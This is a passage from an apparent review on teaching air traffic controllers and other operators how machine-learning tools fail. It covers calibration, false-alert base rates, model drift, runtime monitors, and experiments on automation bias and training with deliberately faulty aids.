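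If nobody has checked a tool's calibration, the operator can still use its ranking. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of antimicrobial-resistance models, makes a similar distinction. An uncalibrated model can rank cases, or work at a fixed alert threshold tested on outside data, but it cannot support a decision that depends on the exact probability. A controller could use such a tool to choose which of two possible conflicts to examine first, but she should not rely on a displayed 99 per cent to skip the check.

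### Why most alerts can be false

Many tools give an alert without a probability. The operator then needs to know how likely the alert is to be real, which depends on both how rare conflicts are and how good the tool is.

Suppose a tool examines 20,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 20 are heading for a conflict. It detects 95 per cent of the conflicts and gives a false alert for 0.5 per cent of the other pairs.

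| | True conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 100 | 119 |
| No alert | 1 | 19,880 | 19,881 |
| Total | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |

Only 19 of the 119 alerts, about 16 per cent, are real. But the tool classifies 19,899 of the 20,000 pairs correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99.5 per cent accuracy. Nearly all of those correct results are the 19,880 safe pairs that cause no alert. A tool that never gave an alert would miss every conflict, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 99.9 per cent.

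In general, with π for the share of pairs in true conflict, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate,

share of alerts that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

If traffic changes so that only 10 pairs in 20,000 are in conflict, the share of alerts that are real falls to about 9 per cent, although the tool performs as before. To make half the alerts real at the original conflict rate, developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5 to about 0.1 per cent without losing detections.

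A controller should still check every alert, because an alert raises the chance that a given pair of aircraft is in conflict from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6. To tell a real alert from a false one, the controller has to use other information, such as the cleared levels or a turn already given. A course can explain this in a few minutes, but that may not be enough to keep people attentive. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, notes that people accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Developers can reduce this effect by cutting false alerts.

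### A deployed model that became less reliable

The US Veterans Health Administration has a well-documented case of this effect. Its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) algorithm estimates each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Developers fitted it to 2016 data, and the agency deployed it in January 2019 for more than five million veterans. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the original formula to recalculate scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with patients' actual outcomes.

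Among veterans whom the algorithm placed in the top tenth for risk, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per cent for the 2020 scores. The researchers estimate that the change added 18,288 false positives. Accuracy was about 89.9 per cent in both years, so anyone who monitored accuracy alone would have seen no problem.

The published figures suggest that the share of correct flags fell mainly because admissions and deaths became less common. The algorithm always flags about a tenth of patients, however many are at risk. Over the period, admissions and deaths fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of all patients, while the algorithm continued to flag about 48 per cent of these cases. That fall alone would reduce the share of correct flags to about 14.4 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the change. Kolla and colleagues also found large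 changes in 19 inputs, many of them measures of how often patients used care, but removing the inputs they had identified did not reduce the drift, which fits the same explanation.

A doctor could hardly have noticed the change, because the expected number of correct flags among 100 flagged patients fell only from about 18 to 14, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of four. The consequences were visible in national figures, where the false-positive share of palliative care referrals rose from 61 to 69 per cent, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

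Staff sometimes get a visible cue, such as a jump in alerts. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues describe a sepsis model that a hospital shut down after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. Their own models showed no surge in alerts during the same period, so the pandemic did not affect every medical model alike. The number of CAN flags could not rise in this way, because the algorithm flags a fixed share of patients.

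### Confident errors and automatic monitors

A tool can give a wrong output with high stated confidence even when conditions are within limits and the inputs look normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how this can happen with a camera-based landing aid. An image may look valid and produce a confident estimate even though the network has not picked up the features it normally relies on. The pilot can detect the error only by checking the estimate against an independent source, such as an instrument landing system or a clear view of the runway, and should discard the estimate if the check shows it is wrong.

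Developers try to catch such errors with monitors, which reject an input or output before anyone uses it. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in an image. Their test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. By a strict standard of accuracy, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

The operational-design-domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor compared four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with those it had produced during correct detections. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

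| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of the network's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 20% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected a given share of images at random would catch about the same share of the errors. The first two monitors did little better than this on ordinary images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor did about twice as well. Together, the three caught nearly half the errors, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, which made up 31 per cent of all images. The network was still wrong on nearly 18 per cent of the images that passed all three.

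The monitors performed very differently on images the researchers deliberately degraded. With heavy random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the two together missed 71 per cent of the errors. The domain monitor could not detect this damage because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude had not changed.

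These monitors were fairly simple and were tested on a small network, and better ones may do more. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too much good data for safety-critical use. For now, a warning from such a monitor is a good reason to stop and check, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the output is right.

### Which failures training can help with

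Training can help when the operator has a cue and can act on it. A controller can learn the tool's stated limits, which aircraft types and procedures it does not cover, and which of her other sources are independent of its data. She can practice using those cues in exercises with deliberately wrong outputs. Nearly all of this knowledge is specific to the system. The main general ideas she needs are that a confidence figure may be badly calibrated and that most alerts for a rare event may be false.

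Operator training does little to help people notice gradual changes in calibration or in the share of alerts that are real, because one person sees too few cases. The provider has to compare predictions with outcomes across all its traffic and decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends this approach for hospital laboratories, with warning and stop thresholds, checks after software changes and a plan for returning to the previous version. It also advises finding the cause of a problem before retraining the model, since retraining would be the wrong response to a faulty scanner.

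When a tool makes a confident error and the operator has no cue that it is wrong, protection has to come from design and procedure. Designers can keep an independent source of information on the display, and the provider can require operators to check the tool's output against it before anyone acts on that output. If a new system removes the independent source to simplify the screen, operators can't make that check, however well trained they are.

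## Whether teaching these concepts improves decisions

A course on machine learning can change what operators know about how models fail, how much they trust a tool, and how well they make decisions with it. Researchers can measure knowledge with a quiz and trust with a questionnaire. A regulator considering mandatory training needs evidence that decisions improve, which is harder to get.

A change in trust can look like an improvement in decisions, as some invented figures show. Suppose controllers accept 90 per cent of a tool's right suggestions and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. After a course, they accept 80 per cent and 50 per cent. If the tool is right 95 times in 100, then for every 100 suggestions they now reject 9.5 more right ones and only 0.5 more wrong ones. A better course would leave acceptance of right suggestions at 90 per cent and cut acceptance of wrong ones to, say, 40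 per cent. A study therefore has to report both rates to show whether decisions improved.

### Short lessons for laypeople

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how literacy lessons affect ordinary people's reliance on a model. It helped inspire the tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people who overestimate their own skill. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), tutorials about a specific model can help people match their reliance to the model's quality. Such tutorials are closer to system-specific knowledge than to a general course on overfitting or the bias-variance trade-off.

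General lessons can raise knowledge in as little as fifteen minutes. The same 2026 paper describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues, who showed people five three-minute videos that explained AI and demonstrated good and bad ways of using ChatGPT. The viewers gained more knowledge and self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability) than a control group that spent the same amount of time. However, neither measure shows whether the viewers would reject a wrong answer, and extra confidence is useful only if ability has also increased.

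### Explaining how accurate a tool is

An instructor might reasonably begin by explaining what a tool's accuracy figure means. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a test of whether such explanation helps. The researchers recruited 316 people online to decide ten loan applications from details such as income and credit history, and analysed the answers of 281 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Participants decided each case alone, saw the system's suggestion, and then made a final decision, with a ten-pence bonus for each correct one.

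One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw that the system was 75 per cent accurate. A third group saw that figure with a comparison, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. The instruction was a phrase on the screen, much shorter than a course.

| Information shown with the suggestion | Participants | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
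| None | 87 | 54% |
| Accuracy figure | 92 | 55% |
| Accuracy figure and comparison | 102 | 48% |

The accuracy figure did not significantly change reliance or the number of correct decisions. Adding the comparison did not significantly change reliance either, but the third group made fewer correct decisions than the other two. A follow-up with 248 people, who each saw comparisons from several domains, also found that comparisons were not enough to produce appropriate reliance.

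The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so accepting every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. The average participant scored 52 per cent. The published averages imply that participants rejected about 2.4 of the seven right suggestions and about 0.6 of the three wrong ones. They were poor judges of when to disagree because the cases were hard. In a pilot without advice, people got 43 per cent right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

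An overall accuracy figure could hardly have solved this problem, because it is the same for every case. It can make people more or less willing to accept suggestions in general, but it doesn't show them which suggestion is wrong. Similarly, a lesson on overfitting doesn't help operators pick out the bad prediction among twenty on the screen.

Participants in the study who were generally inclined to trust automation were more likely to switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong (a correlation of 0.27), but less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong (−0.18). More trust helped them overall because the system was better at the task than they were, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad.

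In the study by He et al., people who rated themselves as good with numbers relied on the system no more appropriately than others. Those who knew the subject of the comparison well felt they understood the system better, but their reliance did not improve. The study had no objective test of understanding, so its conclusion that better understanding does not necessarily improve reliance is based on how well people felt they understood. A lesson with a proper test at the end might do more.

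Telling people that a model is very accurate makes them agree with it slightly more often. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* reports large randomised experiments with laypeople, summarised by He and colleagues. Without a stated accuracy, participants' final decisions agreed with the model about 75 per cent of the time. A stated accuracy of 60 or 70 per cent made no difference, while 90 or 95 per cent raised agreement only to about 80 per cent. The stated figure no longer had an effect once participants learned, halfway through, how accurate the model had actually been. If operators behave similarly, a few weeks of using a tool may influence them more than what an instructor told them about its accuracy.

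### People who already know more about AI

Another way to study literacy is to compare people who already differ in it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023 preprint, published 2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They then received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

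Each participant also received a score for AI background, based on two quiz questions, how much they had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and with applications that use AI. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background to be wary of the algorithm, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

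Their statistical model fits the prediction. Participants with the lowest background score had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm. That chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

The fall at the highest scores is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the paper's summary statistics is 0.86. At 0.86 they give just under 20 per cent, about the same as for people with no background. The modelled curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample more background is associated with more switching in the model. Raw averages, without the statistical controls, peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions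 correctly, so the survey provides very little information about experts.

Because the advice was right or wrong at random, a higher rate of switching answers shows greater reliance on the advice, but not whether people made better decisions. Participants also received no instruction, so the differences may come from other characteristics of people who follow AI news or write programs.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did look at errors. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets resemble trainee operators in some ways, since they are taught about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences, and they expect to use such tools in their work. Their average AI background was 0.41, compared with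 0.25 for the public.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. A second analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The rates were then 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, so the cadets' rate was still less than half the public's.

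In that analysis, however, AI background did not predict errors. The cadets' advantage seems to come from something else, such as military training, the academy's selection of students or greater effort. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, and fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, and their data do not show that AI knowledge was the part that mattered.

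The cadets may also have been more reluctant to change their minds, rather than better at recognising bad advice. Comparing how often each group rejected right advice would test this. The published rates are almost identical, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, but they probably cannot be used for this test. The analysis seems to include rounds where the participant had already given the right answer, and keeping that answer after right advice is not a rejection. The design should have produced about 524 easy rounds with algorithmic advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, and the analysis contains close to that many, 516 and 1,592, so these rounds do not appear to have been removed.

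The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. They had good reason, since they scored 77 per cent in practice and the public scored 52 per cent. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the source had been extensively tested as when they said it was still being tested. The young members of the public made almost no distinction. An instructor would want to encourage attention to how well a tool has been tested, but this could not improve scores in the experiment because the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other.

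### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most demanding test of trained professionals, a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references.

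Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in then scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group.

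These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors harmed only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves, so the result depends little on how good ChatGPT-4o was.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training on how to evaluate a model's output does not reliably protect doctors from its errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse with the same advice. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

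A companion trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), describes at least ten hours of training for every participant and a comparison between working with and without ChatGPT. That design measures how much ChatGPT helps trained doctors. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would have to train only some of the doctors and then show both groups the same wrong advice.

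### Whether literacy breeds overconfidence or distrust

Short courses may leave operators overestimating how well they can judge a tool, and Horowitz and Kahn's survey offers some support for this concern. Switching rose most steeply with familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, from 19 per cent to a peak of 29 per cent. But hearing about AI from friends or in the news is different from instruction with a test at the end. The background score also did not compare what people thought they knew with what they knew, so overconfidence is only one possible explanation.

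There is better evidence that people overestimate their skill at the task itself. *Knowing About Knowing* found this among the lowest-scoring quarter of its participants. In the loan experiment, people held on to their own answers although the system was much better at the task, and He and colleagues suspect the same cause. A course about machine learning does not address this overconfidence. People need to find out how often their own decisions were right, which they can do by practicing on cases with known answers.

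Controllers get constant feedback on their ordinary work, but less on their use of a tool. When a controller rejects a suggestion and another plan works, nobody finds out whether the suggestion would have worked too. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments on what people do when they have little information about a model's performance. Participants' reliance depended strongly on whether the model agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This shortcut is sensible for someone whose confidence is usually justified, but a controller who is confident and wrong would lose trust in a tool that correctly disagreed.

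The opposite objection is that lessons about overfitting and distribution shift will make operators distrust everything a tool produces. The loan experiment gives some reason for concern. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons reminded participants that the system could be wrong, which made relying on it feel riskier. That would explain why the third group did worse, but it is a guess, because neither reported trust nor the rate of switching fell significantly.

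The better-informed groups did not distrust AI altogether. The West Point cadets worried more than the public about its dangers and were less likely to think it more accurate than humans, but they were also more likely to see benefits in it. Their average trust score was 0.61, slightly higher than the public's 0.59. In Pakistan, about 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Their training had not put most of them off the tool, and those who received flawed advice did worse because they trusted it too much.

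On this evidence, neither objection is a good reason to refuse training. But the loan experiment shows that results can get worse without any visible fall in trust. Detecting this requires a test that includes both right and wrong advice, rather than a questionnaire after the course.

### How far the findings apply to controllers and pilots

None of these experiments used licensed controllers or pilots, and none tested a lesson on overfitting or the bias-variance trade-off. The findings from laypeople carry over least to controllers and pilots. The loan participants were beginners, and their unaided judgement was worse than chance. A controller has years of practice and can often recognise a bad suggestion because it conflicts with the traffic picture, without knowing anything about the model. The null result for accuracy figures may still apply, because an overall figure does not identify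 the wrong prediction in either setting.

The doctors are a closer match because they are qualified professionals working in their own field. They had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and still accepted many of the errors. A controller spacing arrivals has far less time, which makes careful checking less likely, but a spacing tool shows a number that the controller can compare with the radar, while a language model produces fluent arguments for its diagnosis. These differences make the size of the effect in Pakistan a poor guide to air traffic control. The result is still a good reason to test people after a course before assuming that it has protected them.

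The aircraft-identification task comes closest to the time pressure of control work, because participants had only seven or ten seconds for each picture. But they faced no consequences for a mistake and worked alone. Controllers always work with procedures and often with a colleague, either of which may catch an error that one person misses.

The frequency of wrong advice also differs greatly. The algorithm's recommendations in the aircraft task were as likely to be wrong as right, and the doctors given flawed advice saw errors in half their cases. With a tool like that, general suspicion does little harm. In the invented example at the start of this section, controllers accepted both right and wrong advice ten percentage points less often after a course. If half of 100 suggestions are wrong, they catch five more errors and reject five more good suggestions. If the tool is right 95 times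 in 100, they reject 19 more good suggestions for every extra error they catch. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore make a course look helpful when it would do more harm than good in service.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators of a good tool will see few mistakes and may stop looking for them. Job experience does not fully protect them either. Kahn and colleagues examined incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft, among other cases, and concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training. Their evidence comes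 from case studies, so it cannot show how much difference any particular course would make.

The case for teaching general machine-learning concepts to operators thus depends mainly on plausibility. Someone who understands distribution shift would plausibly be more careful after a change of route structure, but a one-page list of the procedures a tool does not cover could just as plausibly have the same effect in less time. The experiments so far do not compare the two.

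Such a trial would not have to be very large. Researchers could give one group of controllers a general lesson and another a briefing of the same length on the tool's inputs, limits and known errors. Each controller would then work simulated traffic with a tool that makes 60 suggestions, three of them wrong, and the researchers would count how often controllers rejected right and wrong suggestions. Suppose one group catches 40 per cent of the wrong suggestions and the other 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 100 wrong suggestions in each group. That means 33 or 34 controllers per group, and somewhat more in practice because the same person tends to make similar decisions each time. A third group with no extra teaching would show whether either lesson was worth the time.

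## Practice with a tool that makes mistakes

Operators can also learn how a tool fails by practicing with one that makes mistakes. Instructors put wrong outputs into a simulator exercise, let trainees respond as they would on duty, and then explain what went wrong. Human-factors researchers were testing this method years before the current tools existed, so there is more direct evidence for it than for classroom lessons on machine-learning concepts. The results vary widely with the task.

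### Building an exercise

Suppose an arrival-spacing tool gives too small a distance whenever the flight plan lists the wrong aircraft type. An instructor might choose this failure from a list that draws on developers' tests and operators' reports. It suits an exercise because the trainee can see on the radar that the aircraft is flying faster than the listed type normally does. The instructor takes an hour of ordinary traffic, changes the aircraft type in one flight plan and leaves the other arrivals unchanged.

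The trainee then works the traffic without knowing which figure is wrong, or whether any is. Stopping the exercise to ask her whether a figure looked right would give the answer away. In the debriefing, the instructor replays the moment when the speed and the type first did not match, explains the cause and states a rule for next time. He also reviews the good suggestions she rejected, since otherwise she may simply learn to distrust the tool.

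The debriefing matters because operators rarely get such feedback on duty. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy within a few rounds, but they were told the right answer every time. Trainees may also draw the wrong lesson from an error if nobody explains it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which participants had to describe for themselves where a model was weak. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest.

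### Failures in a simulated life-support system

In the classic experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that people who had experienced failures of the aid in training were less complacent afterwards, meaning they checked its output more thoroughly.

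Two follow-up experiments tested how far this effect extends. Both used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid. The aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, much as a conflict alert does, and diagnosed the fault, which is closer to a recommendation. Participants could check for themselves by looking up tank levels, flow rates and recent trends.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all participants that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group. For the other group, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told participants how well they had detected faults. The researchers analysed the results of 23 engineering students.

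In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the people who had received only the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met misses in training. The percentages imply eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. By the next miss, three faults later, the difference had gone, and about a fifth of each group failed to notice. The first group had apparently learned as much from one miss during the test as the second had from training, but in air traffic control that first miss could be an undetected conflict.

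Practice with missed alarms did not help participants detect wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which some participants met wrong diagnoses during training instead. They checked later diagnoses more carefully, but an exploratory analysis suggested that they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

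Reichenbach and colleagues then tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts. All 88 students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half had also encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
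| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference in the totals is statistically significant, but it depends on only eleven errors. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person, so the protection may already have been fading.

In the longer sessions, people who had met an early failure kept checking more than the others did. They looked at 97 per cent of the relevant information before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and the gap lasted for all four half-hour blocks. The researchers measured no increase in the time they took to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less once it had recovered.

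Of the eleven people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at everything needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An instructor should therefore ask trainees what a reading was, because a record of their mouse clicks or eye movements shows only that they looked.

These experiments all come from one research group in Berlin, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results. The two follow-ups also do not report how often participants rejected correct diagnoses, which is the main risk of making people more suspicious.

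### Exercises that did not improve decisions

More recent experiments with ordinary people online measured both kinds of error, and their results are less encouraging. *Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial on 249 people who answered logic questions with advice from a model. Everyone answered two batches of six questions, and the model was right on four in each batch. Between the batches, they answered four more questions, and the model was wrong on two of them. Half the participants saw the correct answers to these four questions and an explanation of any mistakes they had made. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

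The tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch. The researchers then looked separately at tutorial participants who had misjudged their own scores in the first batch:

- The 37 people who had underrated themselves fell from 73 to 55 per cent accuracy. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they had kept their answer 72 per cent of the time before the tutorial. Afterwards, they did so only 30 per cent of the time.
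- The 50 people who had overrated themselves rose from 46 to 51 per cent, which was not a significant change.

The researchers conclude that the tutorial may harm people who underrate themselves. But regression to the mean could explain much of this pattern. Participants in this study got 57 per cent of the questions right on average. Someone with that long-run accuracy will often score 20 percentage points higher or lower on a batch of six by chance. People who did better than they expected in the first batch had probably been lucky, and would have done worse in the second even without the tutorial. Both groups' scores did move towards the average.

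The study's main positive finding has the same weakness. Among the 87 people in these two groups, the average error in guessing their own score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But this analysis left out everyone who had guessed correctly the first time, so some improvement was likely anyway.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more active exercise. Its 234 participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with advice from a model that was right in eight cases out of ten. The model highlighted the words that had influenced its advice. Three of the four groups then "debugged" the model on eight reviews. They corrected the highlights, judged whether the advice was right, and received feedback. The fourth group worked on the same eight reviews without feedback.

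The debugging groups' accuracy fell slightly afterwards, from 67 to 63 per cent. When the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 28 per cent of cases, down from 34 per cent. People who had started with a wrong answer accepted right advice less often (30 per cent, down from 38), and people who had started with a right answer were no better at resisting wrong advice (61 per cent, down from 64). The researchers found no significant difference when they compared these before-and-after changes across all four groups, including the one without feedback. The exercise therefore did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

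One likely reason for the contrast with Berlin is that the life-support operators could settle the question by looking up a flow rate. Someone reading a hotel review has no second source, so knowing that the model makes mistakes does not help them find the mistakes. This is an inference, since no experiment has varied only whether a second source was available. If it is right, exercises should help controllers more when they can check a spacing figure against the radar than when their display has no independent information.

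### Teaching where a model is strong and weak

A recognisable pattern in the errors can also help when there is no second source. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with blurred road images in which people had to spot traffic lights. They first recorded how 25 people did the task alone and with a model's advice. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar images where people ignored good advice or followed bad advice. A language model described each group, and the researchers taught the resulting rules to new participants. One such rule might be to use the model's answer for daytime city streets and ignore it on motorways.

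Participants without this training scored 77.2 per cent with the model's help, slightly below the 79.0 per cent the model scored alone. Trained participants scored 82.6 per cent and decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. They also used the model's answer more often, so the training did not work by making them generally suspicious. Participants trained with rules from an older algorithm scored 80.4 per cent. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of rules mattered, but the 2.2-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.9.

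The same method had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where people scored about 75 per cent with or without the training. The model was much better than people at this task, and its written explanations sometimes already included signs of uncertainty. Teaching people a tool's weak regions probably adds most when the person and the tool are about equally good but fail on different cases. This may often be true of controllers and their tools, although nobody has tested the method on them.

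### A half-day course for Swedish controllers

The closest test in the profession concerned false surveillance data, not a machine-learning tool. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) describes training eight experienced Swedish controllers to recognise attacks on ADS-B position broadcasts. The exercise took place at the Malmö control centre in February 2025, according to SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership that funded it.

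The controllers worked three simulator runs of 25 minutes each. The first was to get used to the simulator. Before the second, they had a short briefing on six kinds of attack, such as a duplicate aircraft, a false altitude or an aircraft that stops in mid-air for a few seconds. Before the third, they watched an animated video showing how each attack appears on the screen. A correct report earned up to 100 points, depending on how quickly the controller made it, and a wrong report or a missed attack cost up to 100. The researchers adjusted the points for difficulty and divided the total by the number of attacks.

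The average score rose from −391 in the second run to −199 in the third, and seven of the eight controllers improved. Without a control group, Hagl and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the video from that of another 25 minutes of practice. The controllers still performed poorly by the study's own standard, because nobody achieved a positive score.

The controllers may have improved because they became better at detecting attacks or merely because they made fewer wrong guesses. If a controller loses at most 100 points for missing an attack, missed attacks alone cannot push the average below −100. Unless the published scoring rules are incomplete, the controllers must have lost points for several wrong reports per attack.

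One controller wanted to speak to pilots by radio in the simulator instead of typing instructions. Another pointed out that the simulator lacked the equipment that helps controllers at work distinguish a pilot's error from an attack. Practising without a cue that is available on duty is poor preparation, so a provider should run these exercises on displays that match the real ones.

### Where practice breaks down

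The Berlin results suggest that trainees become more careful only about the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. For a conflict-prediction tool, that training would include at least a missed conflict, a false alert and a wrong predicted path. Practice can't directly prepare controllers for failures that the developers haven't discovered, although the habit of comparing the tool with an independent source might help.

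**Errors that are too frequent.** Instructors have to put several errors into a short exercise, and trainees may conclude that the tool is usually unreliable. In *To Err Is AI!*, the model was wrong in half of the debugging cases but in only a fifth of the others. The effect on a sensible operator could be large. Suppose that when a controller and a tool disagree, exactly one of them is right. With p for the share of the tool's advice that is right, q for the share of the controller's own plans that work, and independent errors,

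chance that the tool is right = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If q is 90 per cent and the tool is right half the time, as in such an exercise, the result is 10 per cent and she should keep her own plan. If the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, the result is 68 per cent and she should usually accept its advice, unless she has specific evidence against it. A controller who brought the habit of keeping her own plan from the exercise into service would reject a lot of good advice.

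*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the downside of rejecting advice too readily. Participants received advice that was right in 75 per cent of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 per cent, for a total of 30.5 per cent.

Instructors could reduce this problem by telling trainees the tool's real error rate and by following an exercise that has many errors with a long one that has one or none. Starting with the tool's strengths may also help. In the debugging experiment, 14 people who saw good advice first later matched or beat the model's accuracy without simply copying it, compared with 9 who saw bad advice first and 11 who got no feedback. These differences were not statistically significant.

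The effects of practice may fade, but the Berlin follow-ups tested people on the same day they met the failures, and the Swedish course had no later test. Controllers may work for months before a good tool makes a serious mistake. One participant in the Swedish course said it is hard to stay vigilant for situations that almost never occur. The evidence gives no basis for choosing a refresher interval, so a provider would have to retest its own staff after several months.

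Even when practice works, some errors remain. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or beginners. This sounds stricter than the Berlin results, but is compatible with them if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two people in eleven still overlooked the first missed alarm after practice.

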